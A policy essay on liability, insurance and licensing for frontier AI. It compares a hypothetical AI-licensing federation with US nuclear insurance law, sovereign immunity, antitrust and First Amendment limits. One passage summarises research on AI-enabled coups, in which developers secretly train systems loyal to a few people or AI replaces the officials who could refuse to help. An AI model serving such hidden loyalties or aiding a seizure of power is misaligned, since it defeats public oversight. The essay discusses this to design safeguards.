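After the break-ins of summer 2026, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Two bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents.

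The federation should treat compliance with a licence as evidence, but not proof, that a company took care, because the licensing body cannot foresee every danger. A company that knows of a danger its licence does not mention should still have to act on it.

### When a government is immune

The US government has allowed people to sue it for its employees' negligence since 1946, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1979 an infant, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family claimed that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead, because an agency has no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

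The same distinction would work for a licensing body. The hospital could sue if the body approved the chemist's project without the isolation test that its rules required, but not if the body saw the test results and judged the risk acceptable. No one could sue over the federation's choice of eight systems a year instead of seven.

Without such a rule in the treaty, victims might have no claim. States are generally immune in each other's courts for official acts, and international organisations often have even wider immunity. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity from the victims' lawsuit. The European Union's treaties instead require it to compensate people for damage its institutions cause, although its courts demand proof of a serious breach.

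### Insurance for nuclear accidents

The US Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when power companies wanted a limit on what a reactor accident could cost them and no insurer would cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government promise to pay, and capped total liability.

| Source of compensation | Original Act | 2025, large reactors |
|---|---|---|
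| Private insurance | About $60 million | $500 million for each site |
| Industry pool | None | About $158 million from each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion |
| Government | Up to $500 million | Nothing promised, but Congress could vote to pay more |
| Total | About $560 million | $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge |

The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Estimates of the original private layer vary, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives $50–65 million. The industry pool gradually replaced the government's share. Congress created the pool in 1975 and required owners to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a large accident. By 1982 the pool included 80 reactors and could raise $400 million, and private insurance had grown to $160 million. Together these equalled the old limit, and the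 government's promise to pay ended for large reactors.

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident. If an accident caused $4 billion of damage today, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million. The owners would then pay the other $3.5 billion, split equally among the reactors at about $37 million each. Since owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, some victims might have to wait until the second year to be paid.

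After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner gives up most legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) explains that Congress created an exclusive federal claim for these victims in 1988. Between 1957 and 1964, reactor owners bore this liability even though the government still owned their fuel. A federation that owned an AI system's weights could likewise hold the company that built the system liable for it.

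The Department of Energy pays the full liability of contractors at government nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion for each accident in the United States. But it can fine them for safety violations, and their staff can face criminal penalties. State-owned AI laboratories would need similar penalties, because contractors that do not pay for accidents need another reason to prevent them.

The US system has never had a severe test. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurers had $140 million available then. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who left their homes, but litigation continued until 2003.

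### The case for copying the nuclear scheme

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar law for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law would cap their liability, require them to buy insurance, and let victims claim without proving fault. The hospital would claim from the developer's insurer, and the university and the data-centre company would not be liable.

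Compulsory insurance would also affect how developers behave before an accident. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. An insurance premium replaces an uncertain future loss with a bill that even an overconfident developer has to pay. Insurers could also inspect developers, as American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, does with its own engineers. The nuclear industry's private safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's top managers dismissed by telling the utility's board and the government about warnings the managers had ignored.

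Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall when risks are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. He recommends a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally one they own together. He would not let a developer insure itself through a company it alone owns. The nuclear law on OpenJurist, by contrast, permits self-insurance in the first layer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund this research.

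The invented federation has only three makers, so a pool at the reactor rate of $158 million each would raise only $474 million. To cover the hospital's €3 billion, the responsible maker could carry €500 million of insurance, all three makers could owe the pool €500 million each, and the federation could guarantee the last €1 billion. European states share nuclear risk in a similar way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from several states together.

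An insurer would also need to know what counts as an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI but says the sources and likelihood of AI disasters are less clear. A reactor accident happens at a known site, but a thief could copy a system's weights and use them years later in another country. The federation would have to keep makers liable for stolen copies, at least when poor security made the theft possible.

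### The objection that a cap subsidises risk

The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to critics, the Price-Anderson Act spares the nuclear industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the Act would cap liability at $47.8 billion. Victims would not be compensated for the rest unless Congress voted to pay it.

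A liability cap can also make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose a test costing €30 million a year would halve the yearly chance of a €100 billion AI disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The test would save society an average of €50 million a year. If the maker's liability were capped at €16 billion, the test would save the maker only €8 million a year, so the maker would not run it.

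Trout replies that liability always has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If this maker had €40 billion and no insurance, the test would save it €20 million, still less than the test costs. With a cap of €80 billion and compulsory insurance for the full amount, the test would save the insurer €40 million. The insurer could then require the test or charge less to makers that ran it. This works only if the cap is well above what makers own and the insurer can tell whether the test reduces the risk. If the federation guarantees part of the cover, it should charge makers a yearly fee, because a free guarantee would be a subsidy.

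No cap or insurance fund can compensate for human extinction. A Common Dreams article from October 2026 therefore argues for licensing and a power to stop development, with insurance for smaller disasters. It also proposes that Congress consider making executives who override safety findings personally liable, without letting their companies or insurers pay on their behalf. This might make executives more careful, but it could also discourage them from asking for findings they would then have to act on.

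### The case against a powerful licensor

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, became suspicious when AI companies asked for both regulation and an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he thought this would protect established companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

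Ordinary safety rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic's draft bill follows an earlier framework that, according to Baker Botts, would have covered only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. But a limit of eight systems has to cover everyone who wants to build an advanced system, and the three makers that already hold places would gain from keeping the limit low.

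In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competing companies discover which ideas work, while officials who control the technology would decide which companies and technical methods to support. He mainly opposes government ownership and accepts generally applicable regulation. But a licensing body that chose between nine research plans would make the kind of decision he warns about.

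In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball objects to licensing itself. He doubts that one body could understand the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology, and he expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body. He would rely on transparency rules, government tests for national security risks and private organisations that check companies' claims. Under a research-only scheme, the licensing body would not have to judge every commercial use of AI, but it would still decide who could build the most capable systems.

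*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could create a worse danger by helping a leader or small group seize power. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, but advanced AI could do much of their work. A leader might command AI systems openly loyal to him, a developer might secretly train systems to serve a few people, or a small group might have exclusive use of AI abilities such as hacking and military planning.

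A research-only licence reduces some of these dangers by keeping systems out of armies and ministries. But it also leaves the public without comparable systems, so anyone who misused a licensed one would face weaker opposition. That person might be the head of the licensing body. An official who could take over all three makers in an emergency would control every advanced system in the federation.

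### How to limit the licensing body

Several makers are harder to capture than one. If someone secretly trained a system to serve a small group, staff from another maker could test it and might notice. For the same reason, the licensing body should need a court's approval to take over more than one maker at a time.

The licensing body should publish its criteria before makers apply and give written reasons for each decision. The ninth applicant would then have something specific to challenge. US courts already require something similar. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradicted its evidence.

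But fixed criteria soon become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, which took too little computation to train, even though this small model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The licensing body therefore needs some freedom to revise its criteria for later applications.

Recent US proposals give different people the power to stop a model. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to address imminent catastrophic risks, while another bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain disasters. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order first, which could be too slow for a system that may be attacking hospitals. An emergency suspension followed by a court hearing within days would suit the federation better.

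An elected assembly could have the power to reject the yearly number, but not to award or cancel individual licences, since that power would lead makers to lobby its members for places. Similarly, the United States Congress has been able since 1996 to cancel an agency's new rule by a majority in each house, though the president can veto the cancellation. A federation would have no president, so the assembly's vote could be final.

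Authority can also be divided between agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two tasks to separate bodies. In the federation, the licensing body could propose the yearly number and grant licences while a separate inspectorate examined the makers. A new licence would need both bodies' approval, but either one alone could stop a system.

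In the United States, state governments could be a further check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the Act itself. States could then keep stricter rules if federal officials did nothing.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

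An American AI company could challenge the licensing scheme under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which people cannot read. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. In a case about an encryption program, a federal appeals court distinguished object code from source code, which programmers read, but its decision does not bind other courts.

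If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before someone may speak. Courts allow licensing if there are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. A court might not require these safeguards if the rule did not concern the content of a model's output. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would have to be narrow and serve a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher think that preventing such weapons could meet this test but that some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

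A yearly limit on the number of AI systems would be harder to defend than a safety standard. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld radio licensing partly because there were not enough frequencies for everyone. AI systems have no such shortage, so the government would have to explain why a system over the limit was dangerous even though it had passed every test. The limit would be easier to defend if it were based on how many systems inspectors can examine than if governments had simply negotiated it.

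Restrictions on publishing research face the hardest legal test, because the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher note that AI's destructive potential has not yet been demonstrated in the way the atomic bomb's was. A law that only labelled research secret would achieve little unless the government was prepared to go to court to stop publication.

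Congress would have to authorise the scheme explicitly. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is one. Ordinary rulemaking could also take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule, because it can involve two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days. Congress could shorten this by exempting the licensing rules from some of these steps. It should also state that a place lasts only one year, or a maker might claim a right to keep it.

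US courts might not enforce a yearly number that other governments had helped to set. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide members may make under exemptions from a ban. An environmental group asked a US court to enforce one of these decisions, but in 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that the decision was not binding law in the United States. Congress or a US agency might therefore have to adopt the federation's number as domestic law each year.

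### Why companies should not set the limit themselves

If the three makers agreed among themselves to build only eight systems a year, they could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

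European law carries similar risks. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a maximum standard of safety could face the same accusation.

Companies can still cooperate on safety in other ways. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US officials doubt such work needs an antitrust exemption, and that the Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance. A 2014 policy already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that a proposal by Senators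 Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the exchange of information about threats such as loss of control. A joint limit on the number of systems would go well beyond sharing information.

A limit set by statute largely avoids the antitrust problem, because the makers obey a law instead of agreeing with each other. Congress can pass a new law that permits or requires what an older one would forbid. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that made raisin growers hold back part of their crop, reasoning that the Sherman Act did not apply to a state's own policy. Makers can also lobby together for a limit, since US law protects joint petitions to the government.

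The protection weakens if makers control the body that sets the limit. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not exempt from competition law, because the state did not actively supervise it. The three makers should therefore have no votes in the licensing body. They would remain liable for private deals that the law did not require, such as agreeing who would apply for each place.

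### Powers in the invented federation

Under the rules suggested here, each party in the hospital case would have the following powers. "The court" means a federation court that any of them could use.

| Who acts | Whom they can remove | What they can overrule | Whom they can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Nobody | Nothing | The maker, without proving fault, and the federation if the licensing body skipped a required step |
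| The university | Nobody | Nothing | The maker for breaking their contract, and the licensing body for an unlawful refusal |
| A maker | Nobody | Nothing | The licensing body or the inspectorate, over a refusal or suspension |
| The licensing body | A maker, by withdrawing its licence | A maker's decision to keep a system running | A maker that does not pay its fees or penalties |
| The inspectorate | Nobody | A licence, by stopping the system until a prompt court hearing | A maker that refuses an inspection |
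| One member government | Its own representative in the federation | Nothing | The licensing body, or another member that breaks the treaty |
| The elected assembly | The heads of the licensing body and the inspectorate, by a two-thirds vote | The yearly number | Nobody |
| The court | Nobody | Any unlawful decision by the licensing body or the inspectorate | Nobody |
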